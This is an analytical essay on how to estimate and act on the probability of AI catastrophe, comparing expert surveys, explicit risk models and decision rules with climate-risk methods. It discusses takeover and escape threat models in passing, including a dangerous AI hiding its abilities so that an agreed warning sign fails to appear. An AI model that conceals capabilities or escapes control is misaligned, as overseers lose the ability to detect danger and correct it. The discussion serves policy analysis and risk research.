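### From beliefs to a percentage

Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe goes through a few similar stages without writing them down. They decide what the question means, including which outcomes count and whether to assume governments will respond. They think of arguments, possible futures and perhaps historical comparisons, form an impression of how likely the catastrophe is, and turn that impression into a number, usually a round one.

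Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to explain their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, point out that these explanations were not based on quantitative models, especially for what would happen after someone built powerful AI. One possibility forecasters considered was that an AI would cool the Earth to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

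| Test | Density for climate sensitivity | One person's estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Can others reproduce it? | Yes, with the same code, data and starting density | They can ask the person again but cannot repeat the reasoning |
| Can an analyst rerun it for a new policy? | Yes, by combining the same density with a new emissions path | No, the person has to make a new judgement |
| Does it give a whole distribution? | Yes, over all values of climate sensitivity | Usually only one number for one event |
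| Can data test its parts? | Often, as with clouds and ocean heat | Only if the person states the parts |

A single number leaves out most of the distribution a planner needs, as the earlier example of escape and tyranny showed, but surveys can ask for more. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for three pairs of years and probabilities for milestones in AI progress, then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. Grace's team, not the respondents, chose the family of curves. The survey's main question about extinction asked for only one probability.

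### How much the answers depend on the question

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They expected wording to matter, so they gave different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first.

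Three groups also each answered a different question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The first question covered any AI advances, the second only a failure to control AI, and the third only the next 100 years. The first includes the other two, so its answer should be at least as high, but its median was 5% and one of the narrower questions had a median of 10%. The medians are therefore inconsistent as estimates of the same population's beliefs, although no individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version.

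AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the survey's leader responds to criticism, treats the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. That is fair if the aim is to show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. But for a planner, a policy can be worth twice as much if the risk is 10% rather than 5%. The choice between mean and median matters even more, since the mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, over three times the median.

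The format of the answer can affect people's estimates far more than the wording of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. The median was nearly a million times lower in another group, which answered in the form "1 in X" after reading examples of rare events such as being killed by lightning. Since the second group had both a different format and examples, we can't tell which had the larger effect. The examples may have pulled people towards tiny numbers, just as percentages pull them towards numbers between 1 and 99.

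AI researchers might be less easily swayed. AI Impacts argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% would type 0% or 1% rather than 5%. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, also expected a smaller effect on experts because most had already thought about the subject. Even so, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

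People's answers may also be inconsistent. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, includes a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. They estimated the overall chance that an AI system outside human control would cause a catastrophe, and the chance of each of six steps leading to one. The average overall estimate was 23.2%, but multiplying the average estimates for the steps gives 18.7%. Among the 14 people who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

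Gaps like these can appear even when every respondent is coherent. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Their overall estimates should be 81% and 1%, which average 41%. But the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. People who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, so at least part of the gap in the survey could have arisen this way.

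Unclear definitions cause a different problem. Respondents to that survey disagreed about what "alignment" meant, and some wanted to give answers with two peaks but could not. In Grace's survey, "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" combines outcomes that a planner might value differently, and AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability applies to literal extinction.

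Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that adapted Grace's general question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. The survey also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and took place more than two years later. The comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed.

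About 15% of the 20,000 researchers Grace's team contacted took part. That is better than the 4% in a similar survey, but with no answers from the other 85%, the true median could in principle be almost anything. AI Impacts relies on indirect evidence that worried researchers did not skew the result. The invitation did not mention risk, respondents received about $50, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. People who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%.

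Some researchers do decline to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts later asked people who had declined to give their reasons. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned concerns about the consequences of such research. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how common Dietterich's reaction is.

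### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against basing policy on such estimates is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people can do, for example by banning the release of open AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. If the justification is a probability, somebody has to be able to explain where it came from.

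They find no such explanation for estimates of AI catastrophe, which they think rest on neither similar past events nor a trusted theory. Forecasters have used animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but these give little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency changes with size. Estimates for AI depend instead on personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the middle half of AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12%.

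Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is little reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimates for very unlikely events, because ordinary records are almost no evidence of skill with such events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one would score higher. This figure assumes the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

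The number is so large because each forecaster's score depends much more on which questions they happen to get than on the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and if every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would do. Forecasters could conceivably build such a record, but the whole tournament had only 172 questions, and success in forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

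Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules could add to the bias. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something almost impossible loses very little. A forecaster unsure whether to say 0% or 1% therefore has a reason to say 1%.

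The evidence on selection bias is mixed. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5%, so worried activists probably did not produce Grace's result. But even those respondents had chosen to work on AI, and that choice could still bias the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their essay that policymakers turn such numbers back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. By September 2026 the numbers had reached a much larger audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers discuss a 10%, 20% or higher chance of catastrophe. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had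 drawn more than 110 million views.

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments cannot avoid guessing. AI Impacts argues that a decision to rush a technology or regulate it carefully already depends on guesses about its benefits and harms, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says published forecasts give people a starting point, so they can say whether they are more or less worried and why. But he concedes that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number from a "black box" and prefer analysts who can explain the mechanisms.

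A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. They place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, and recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk were high. A rule that favours policies acceptable under many estimates of the risk has to consider high estimates too.

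Another reader thought AI risk had no clear baseline. Analysts can imagine companies that make no effort to cut emissions, but an AI company that made no effort to control its systems would have nothing to sell, so some safety work is part of ordinary business. This is a good objection to a single estimate of AI risk "without mitigation". It is a weaker objection to policy-conditional probabilities, because a planner can compare two described policies without knowing what would happen if nobody tried to control AI.

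### Judgement in the climate densities

Climate scientists also make judgements, beginning with the starting density, and they can describe very different choices as neutral. Suppose one team considers every climate sensitivity between 1°C and 10°C equally likely. Before looking at any data, it gives a 61% chance to values above 4.5°C. Another team treats every value of λ over the corresponding range as equally likely. Because sensitivity is 3.9/λ, sensitivities above 4.5°C correspond to a narrow range of λ, and this team gives them only a 14% chance.

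More precise measurements reduce the effect of the starting density but may not remove it. If observations give a λ of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.4, the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C becomes 37% for one team and 13% for the other. If the standard error is 0.2, the chances are about 4% and 1.5%. Estimates of AI catastrophe have no equivalent measurement to bring people with different starting points closer together.

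The prior set that Millner and colleagues used shows this dependence. Three of the underlying studies each supply two of the 20 curves, one starting from experts' opinions about climate sensitivity and the other from a uniform density. Millner and colleagues' planner treats the two curves in each pair as rival scientific models, although they differ mainly in a judgement made before looking at the data.

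For some parts of the climate, models are inadequate and scientists rely on interviews with experts, which produced the probabilities of an Atlantic circulation collapse discussed earlier. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published estimates of how much ice sheets will add to sea levels, based on the judgements of 22 experts. The experts gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of ice loss for two specified amounts of warming, and Bamber's team tested them on questions with known answers. Their judgements therefore met some standards that most estimates of AI risk do not. AI researchers could ask for judgements in the same form, although good test questions would be harder to find.

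### Explicit models of AI catastrophe

Some estimates of AI risk do come from explicit models. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used a similar chain, but assumed the invention of human-level AI and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse.

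| Step | Carlsmith | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and acts, by 2070 | 65% | Assumed |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | Not included | 62.5% |
| It ends up in situations where it can do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
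| The damage grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| All steps | 5% | 18.7% |

Anyone can check the arithmetic and see where two people disagree. An analyst can work out what a policy would achieve. If better research halved the 40% chance that safe systems are much harder to build, Carlsmith's total would fall by half, provided the other steps stayed the same. Ten reviewers put their own numbers into his structure. But the numbers are personal judgements, and the structure leaves out dangers that do not follow this path. Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%, but the essay's author could not find any new published values for the steps.

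*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* replaced the survey's averages with distributions and arrived at a "best estimate" of only 1.6%. The estimate is low because multiplying uncertain steps produces a lopsided spread of results, and the essay reports something closer to the typical result than to the mean. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%, independently of the other. The overall risk is then 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%. Three of the four cases are at or below 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two averages (50% × 50%). A planner who maximises expected value should still use the mean, so the low estimate gives them no reason to spend less on prevention.

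Economists have built a model with more structure. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider transformative AI, meaning machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They write p₁ for the chance that it arrives, p₂ for the chance that it then takes over important decisions, and p₃ for the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. Even if its goals begin well, there is a chance p₄ that it cannot correct them when circumstances change. The probability of doom is

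p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

They chose values that roughly reproduce the totals given by well-known people, and named each combination. The last column below shows the risk if a policy made every well-intentioned system able to correct its goals, so that p₄ was zero. That column is not from their paper.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Risk | Risk if p₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.8% | 12.5% |
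| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.5% | 9% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.2% | 8% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 0.2% |

In the two scenarios with risks of nearly 20%, the policy would lower the risk by about 6 and 10 percentage points. A planner could learn from this difference only if the four inputs had some basis. Growiec and Prettner say that, to their knowledge, nobody had asked experts for these inputs, and they call their own values "rough numerical guesses". Many other combinations of inputs give about the same risk. For example, if p₁ and p₃ were 1 and p₂ were 0.2, the risk would be 20% and the policy would not lower it.

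They use these guesses less than the table might suggest. In the economic part of their paper, they ask how much risk a planner should accept for faster growth, and how much the planner should pay to remove that risk. They find that even a small risk justifies large spending on safety. They do not need to know the actual risk to reach this answer, but it depends on how much the planner values extreme wealth. If utility can rise without limit, the possible gains may outweigh the danger of extinction. Their model also assumes that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over, which leaves out misuse and accidents.

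### Equal weights for whom?

Once a planner has some priors, most rules require second-order weights. Even a planner who uses equal weights must first choose what to count. Suppose nine sceptics put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and one concerned expert puts it at 20%. The average is 2.1% if each expert gets equal weight and 10.05% if each camp does. If the nine sceptics reason from two different models, one about slow adoption and one about the difficulty of killing everyone, and the concerned expert reasons from a third, equal weight for each model gives 6.7%.

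An ambiguity-averse planner still has to choose between weighting by expert and weighting by camp. With a loss of 100 and the exponential rule used earlier, at α = 0.1, the planner treats the disagreement as equivalent to a known risk of 5% when weighting by expert and 14.3% when weighting by camp. Only maxmin gives the same answer either way. The problem is milder in the climate prior set, where the three studies with two curves each together get 30% of the weight if every curve counts equally and about 18% if every study does.

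How much nine similar opinions should count depends on how independent they are. Suppose each sceptic's estimate contains an error, and the errors of any two sceptics have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n estimates then reduces the error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is zero, the nine sceptics count as nine, and if ρ is one, they count as one, so weighting by expert and weighting by camp are the two extremes. At ρ = 0.5 they count as 1.8, and the planner's average is 7.2%. Even a thousand sceptics would count as fewer than two.

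Climate researchers can estimate some of this dependence by tracing shared code, comparing models' errors with observations, or replacing a shared component and rerunning the model. The influence of shared reading, friends and employers on experts is harder to measure. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, according to a passage from the full report quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Those experts may have learned their views from one another, or they may have attended because they already held them, and researchers can't run an experiment that changes whom the experts knew to find out which.

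Two experts who share a source because they both accept the same sound argument will agree for a good reason, just as two modelling teams may borrow the same good code. A planner who gives experts less weight because they have read the same books could end up favouring people who have read nothing on the subject. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This might be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people choose to learn about it, so familiarity alone is a weak reason to give someone more weight.

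A good record on related questions would be a better reason to give some experts more weight. Bamber's team weighted its experts by their answers to the test questions. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports combining opinions. But short-term accuracy was only weakly related to views of long-term risk, so it gives little help in choosing between camps. The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This slightly favours the sceptics if skill at predicting people goes with good judgement about AI, which nobody has shown.

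## Adapting the methods to AI risk

Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with the differences between climate models and AI risk camps. Some proposals would change what the camps give the planner, by building a shared model, asking for a different kind of number or lengthening the list of catastrophes. Others would keep the camps' estimates and change how the planner chooses a policy.

### A shared model with each camp's own values

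If each camp reasons from its own model, a modeller can try to build a single model that covers all of their views and let each camp fill in its own numbers. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) has tried this, starting from a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah showing how the main disputes about AI depend on one another. According to *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team reviewed the literature, consulted experts and turned the diagram into a software model that can hold probabilities.

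Each node in the model is a disputed claim, and an arrow between two nodes means that the answer to one affects the probability of the other. For example, whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it might try to redesign itself, which affects how suddenly its abilities could grow. The model starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI, continues through the ways people might build very capable systems and the effects of safety research, and ends with several kinds of failure. A camp that filled in every node would get a probability for each kind of failure, and its opponents could see which nodes led to it. This helps because the same headline estimate can come from very different causes.

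The usual next step would be to ask experts whether the graph was right, average their numbers at each node and run simulations. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post by the project, explains why the team could not start there. Some experts think AI will share human aims by default, while others think hardly any possible AI systems would. The team treats this as a difference in basic assumptions rather than in estimates. Experts also dispute the terms, and someone who rejects the idea of "high-level machine intelligence" cannot sensibly say when it will arrive. Questions about more specialised ideas may get useful answers only from people who already worry about them, which would bias the results. The team therefore began by asking people to sort cards with terms on them into groups and explain their choices. When it wrote the post, it had tested this only internally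 and had no clear way to summarise the results.

Members of the project later built a smaller numerical model from Joseph Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe. Users can enter their own probabilities or those of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose median total was about 9%. The model gives no total for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept the six steps. Broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, did not fit anywhere in the chain, so the modellers calculated a separate estimate from them and let users choose its weight. The shared model therefore needs the same kind of subjective weights as a set of separate models.

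People disagree even about whether the chain should list conditions for catastrophe or conditions for survival. Suppose someone gives each of six independent conditions an 80% chance. If a catastrophe requires all six, the risk is 26%, but if survival requires all six, the risk is 74%. Carlsmith's chain lists conditions for catastrophe, while people who think many things must go right for humanity to survive prefer to list conditions for survival.

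The modellers cite a dispute over old oil platforms off the California coast, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after working with a shared model. The result is encouraging, but the platforms already existed and everyone agreed on what they were.

### Belief and plausibility

Another proposal is to keep the camps separate but have them report more than a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. A die might have three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. At least one of the six sides has a star, so Lohn calls one sixth the Belief in rolling a star. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is four sixths. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one third,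 the share of stars among the visible sides.

For AI, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the matching probability as C/(C + N), which ignores I. A concerned expert with a probability of 25% and a sceptic with 0.1% could therefore have the same Belief, 0.05%, if N were 0.15% for the concerned expert and 49.95% for the sceptic. They would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe.

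In Lohn's worked example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Their combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on how the analyst treats contradictions. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
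| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

In the first row, the combined evidence fails to support a catastrophe only if both experts are ignorant, which has a chance of 85% × 80%, or 68%. In the second, the experts contradict each other 29% of the time. They agree on a catastrophe 3% of the time, which is 4.2% of the remaining 71%.

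The spread from 3% to 32% shows how much a bare "15%" leaves out, and asking experts about their ignorance would take little effort. But both rules treat the experts as independent, so they would count two people who had read the same arguments as two pieces of evidence. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for that case, which gives a Belief of 5.2% for the experts in the last two rows, close to their individual figures of 4.5% and 6%.

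Lohn also acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes. In a well-known kind of example, one expert assigns 99% to escape and 1% to an accident, while another assigns 99% to tyranny and 1% to an accident. Combining their views with Dempster's rule makes an accident certain, because it is the only outcome both experts allow.

Belief and Plausibility are also not enough to choose a policy. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% might suggest an expected loss anywhere from 3 to 32 units. A planner would still need a rule for acting on that range, and a separate Belief and Plausibility for each policy.

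### Catastrophes for underwriters to price

Neither a shared model nor Lohn's extra questions would help with a catastrophe that nobody has described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one team write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and having insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The idea comes from American terrorism insurance, where a federal programme once asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction.

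After each round, an agency would add the new scenario to its estimate of total risk, publish the result and commission another. If the underwriters expected a scenario to happen once in 200 years and cost $300 billion, it would add $1.5 billion to expected annual losses. An analyst who never wrote scenarios and had only a 20% chance of thinking of this one would underestimate those losses by $1.2 billion on average. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, which should make the underwriters less likely to give a scenario a high probability just because it is frightening.

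The Atlanta exercise is a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities, because insurers estimated only what the bomb would cost. They know a great deal about buildings and wages but have no comparable knowledge of how often a terrorist will use AI to design a nerve agent, one of the paper's examples, so that probability would be another expert judgement. Carpenter and colleagues accept that there would be no real event to check the estimates against. Their model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, but underwriters who shared a mistaken view of AI could all be wrong in the same direction.

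By design, the method also counts only sudden losses, so it leaves out slow changes such as the gradual loss of human influence, which is one camp's main concern. Extinction is hard to include because nobody would be left to make a claim. The team will also fail to imagine some possibilities, however many scenarios it writes. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a long list may make an analyst too confident that little is missing.

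### Three camps and three policies

An example with invented numbers makes the other proposals easier to compare. A government can carry on as before, require testing before developers release advanced AI, or halt advanced development. A catastrophe causes a loss of 100, testing a loss of 1 and a halt a loss of 10. The table gives each camp's probability of catastrophe under each policy and the expected loss, including the loss from the policy itself. The example assumes that the camps mean the same thing by a catastrophe and can estimate its probability under policies they oppose.

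| | Carry on | Testing | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape camp | 50%, loss 50 | 45%, loss 46 | 20%, loss 30 |
| Normal-technology camp | 3%, loss 3 | 1%, loss 2 | 3%, loss 13 |
| Camp that fears rivals | 10%, loss 10 | 12%, loss 13 | 30%, loss 40 |
| Average loss | 21 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Worst loss | 50 | 46 | 40 |

A planner who gives the camps equal weight chooses testing, and a maxmin planner chooses a halt.

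### Allowing every camp to be wrong

Both planners act as if one of the camps must be right. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop that assumption. They call the models that a planner has some reason to use "structured", and let the planner also consider "unstructured" models, which are simply other probability distributions. The further an unstructured model is from the structured ones, the less it counts. If Q is the set of structured models, the value of a policy f is

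V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

Here p can be any distribution, and R(p‖q) is its relative entropy from q, the average of log(p/q) under p. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. An imaginary opponent picks the p that makes the policy look worst, subject to a penalty for moving away from the models, and λ sets the size of that penalty. If λ is infinite, the opponent can't move away from the models, and the rule becomes maxmin over the original models. A lower λ means more fear that all of the models are wrong.

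For a policy that costs c and leaves a probability p of a catastrophe costing 100, one camp's adjusted loss works out as

c + λ ln(1 − p + p e^(100/λ)).

The planner calculates this for every camp and judges each policy by its highest adjusted loss.

| λ | Carry on | Testing | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50 | 46 | 40 | Halt |
| 50 | 71.7 | 68.7 | 63.5 | Halt |
| 20 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 86.2 | Testing |
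| 5 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 104.0 | Carry on |

With enough fear of error, this planner eventually does nothing. At λ = 20, the planner treats the escape camp's 45% as about 99%, and when every policy seems almost certain to end in catastrophe, the cheapest one looks best. This kind of caution also favours policies that eliminate a danger over policies that only reduce it. At λ = 50, lowering a risk from 50% to 45% is worth 4 instead of 5, but removing a 1% risk is worth about 3 instead of 1.

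Economists often choose λ by asking how far a model could be from the truth before the available data would reveal the error. Temperature records allow this test for a climate model, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. The rule also cannot correct a probability of zero, although it protects against other wrong probabilities. Relative entropy is infinite if p allows something that q rules out, so an event that every camp thinks is impossible, or that nobody has listed, keeps a probability of zero.

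Hansen and Sargent use separate penalties for two kinds of doubt. One parameter, ξ₁, limits changes to the weights w_θ on the models, and another, ξ₂, limits changes to the probabilities inside each model. If both penalties use relative entropy, the value of a policy is

V = −ξ₁ ln Σ w_θ e^(−V_θ/ξ₁), where V_θ = −ξ₂ ln E_θ[e^(−u/ξ₂)].

When ξ₂ is infinite, this is the smooth ambiguity rule with the exponential φ used earlier, and α equals 1/ξ₁. As ξ₁ approaches zero, it becomes the rule in the table above. If the two parameters are equal, only the average of the models' distributions matters, so the planner treats two estimates of 12% the same as one of 20% and one of 4%. Hansen and Sargent consider that setting too restrictive for many problems. A planner who wants to respond to disagreement between camps has to trust the weights on the camps either less or more than the probabilities within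 them, and needs a reason for the difference.

### Changing course at a warning sign

Robust decision making focuses less on the decision rule and more on improving the policies. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes it as a way to stress-test strategies, much like the search through simulated futures recommended for climate policy in 2004. Once analysts find the futures in which a policy does badly, they change the policy and test it again.

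In the example, the analyst could measure failure by regret. The largest regret is 20 for carrying on, 16 for testing and 30 for a halt, so testing is the minimax regret choice. But if the government considers a regret above 10 unacceptable, all three policies fail. Testing fails only according to the escape camp, which suggests adding something to the testing policy that this camp would value.

Suppose the government requires testing now and promises a halt if an agreed warning sign appears. The escape camp thinks there is a 50% chance that the sign will appear in time, and that a halt would then work as well as one today. Its expected loss is halfway between 46 and 30, or 38. The camp that fears rivals gives the sign a 10% chance, so its expected loss rises from 13 to 15.7. The normal-technology camp gives it 2%, and its expected loss rises from 2 to 2.2. (These figures assume that the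 sign is equally likely whether or not the future would end badly. A sign that mostly appeared when AI was dangerous would be more useful.)

The plan's largest regret is now 8, so it passes. Its average loss of 18.6 and worst loss of 38 are also lower than those of any original policy. The averager, the maxmin planner and the minimax regret planner would all choose it.

The plan works because the camps can agree on how to respond to a warning sign without agreeing on how likely it is. Mengesha (2026) makes this point about AI companies and governments in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and proposes a public registry of their plans. An authority would describe possible crises, and developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Some might post bonds, which they would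 lose if they failed to act. Leading developers' safety policies already include thresholds for action, but Mengesha argues that these mostly cover one company's own systems and one type of danger at a time.

A badly chosen sign could spoil the plan. If the escape camp thought a dangerous AI system would hide its abilities, it might give the sign only a 5% chance of appearing in time. The largest regret would then be 15.2, hardly better than for testing alone, and the maxmin planner would again choose an immediate halt. A sign can also be too easily triggered. If the camp that fears rivals gave it a 50% chance of appearing, the largest regret would be 16.5, slightly worse than without the plan. Mengesha adds that false alarms damage trust and create pressure to relax the standards, and that monitoring tends to decay into occasional check-ins unless someone keeps funding it.

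Climate and environmental policy already use adaptive plans, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends the same principles for AI. It also warns that AI systems may change abruptly and that the effects may spread quickly to other systems. A government waiting for a warning sign about AI might therefore have much less time to respond than a coastal city that raises its sea wall as the water rises. It would have to prepare any halt before the sign appeared.

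### Bargaining between camps

A planner can also treat the camps as parties with interests instead of combining their probabilities, most simply by dividing resources among them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has split its money between "worldviews" in this way, with each share funding the projects that look best under that worldview. A government with $300 million for AI research could give a third to work on controlling AI, a third to resilience and a third to keeping ahead of rivals. This is sensible if the first grants in each area do the most good, and it prevents any extreme camp from taking the whole budget. But some policies, such as a halt to AI development, cannot be divided, and the camps might spend their shares working against one another.

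For policies that can't be divided, the camps could bargain. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied bargaining between moral theories as a way to decide when someone is unsure which theory is right. The standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the agreement with the largest product of the sides' gains, each measured against what that side would get if the talks failed. Changing the units in which one camp measures its gains doesn't change the result, so the planner doesn't have to put the camps' values on a common scale.

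The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the government would carry on as before, there is no new policy, because the camp that fears rivals rejects testing, a halt and the plan with a warning sign. It expects each of them to make things worse. Under the plan, it expects a loss of 15.7, compared with 10 without it.

Suppose instead that if the camps fail to agree, a lottery gives each a one-third chance of imposing its favourite policy. The escape camp would choose a halt, the normal-technology camp would choose testing, and the camp that fears rivals would choose to carry on. Their expected losses from the lottery are 42, 6 and 21, respectively. None of the three original policies is better than the lottery for every camp. A mixture with about a 73% chance of testing and a 27% chance of a halt is better for all three, but the gains are small. The plan with a warning sign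 is much better, with losses of 38, 2.2 and 15.7, and it is Nash's solution when it is an option.

| Method | Choice from the original policies | Choice with the warning-sign plan added |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Testing | Warning-sign plan |
| Maxmin | Halt | Warning-sign plan |
| Penalty rule, λ = 20 | Testing | Warning-sign plan |
| Penalty rule, λ = 5 | Carry on | Carry on |
| Minimax regret | Testing | Warning-sign plan |
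| Bargaining, government carries on if talks fail | Carry on | Carry on |
| Bargaining, lottery if talks fail | 73% testing, 27% halt | Warning-sign plan |

Both camps accept the warning-sign plan, but for conflicting reasons, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The escape camp thinks the sign has a good chance of appearing in time, while the camp that fears rivals thinks it probably won't appear. If both gave the sign a 10% chance, the escape camp would prefer the lottery, and at 50% the camp that fears rivals would. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", because people support the same option for reasons that cannot all be correct.

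Bargaining may also settle a dispute too early, when research could still resolve it. Koçak and colleagues suggest negotiation, translation or reframing for disagreements about values and definitions. They think evidence can change forecasts, and that research and critical tests can narrow disputes about causes. Most of the conflict over existential risk seems to be about causes. A bargain would give a camp the same influence whether its forecasts had been good or bad, unless the planner changed that camp's bargaining position as evidence came in.

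### Whether one averaged prior would do

A Bayesian could say that all of this is unnecessary, because a planner could average the camps' probabilities. Hansen and Sargent's work supports part of this objection. They show that if a planner gives some weight to every model in a finite set, no other policy does at least as well as the chosen one under every model and better under at least one. Under further conditions, every policy that passes this test is the best one for some choice of weights. In the example, an averager who gave the escape camp more than about 54% and split the rest equally would choose a halt, as the maxmin planner does. The Bayesian could reasonably ask why the planner doesn't state those weights and defend them.

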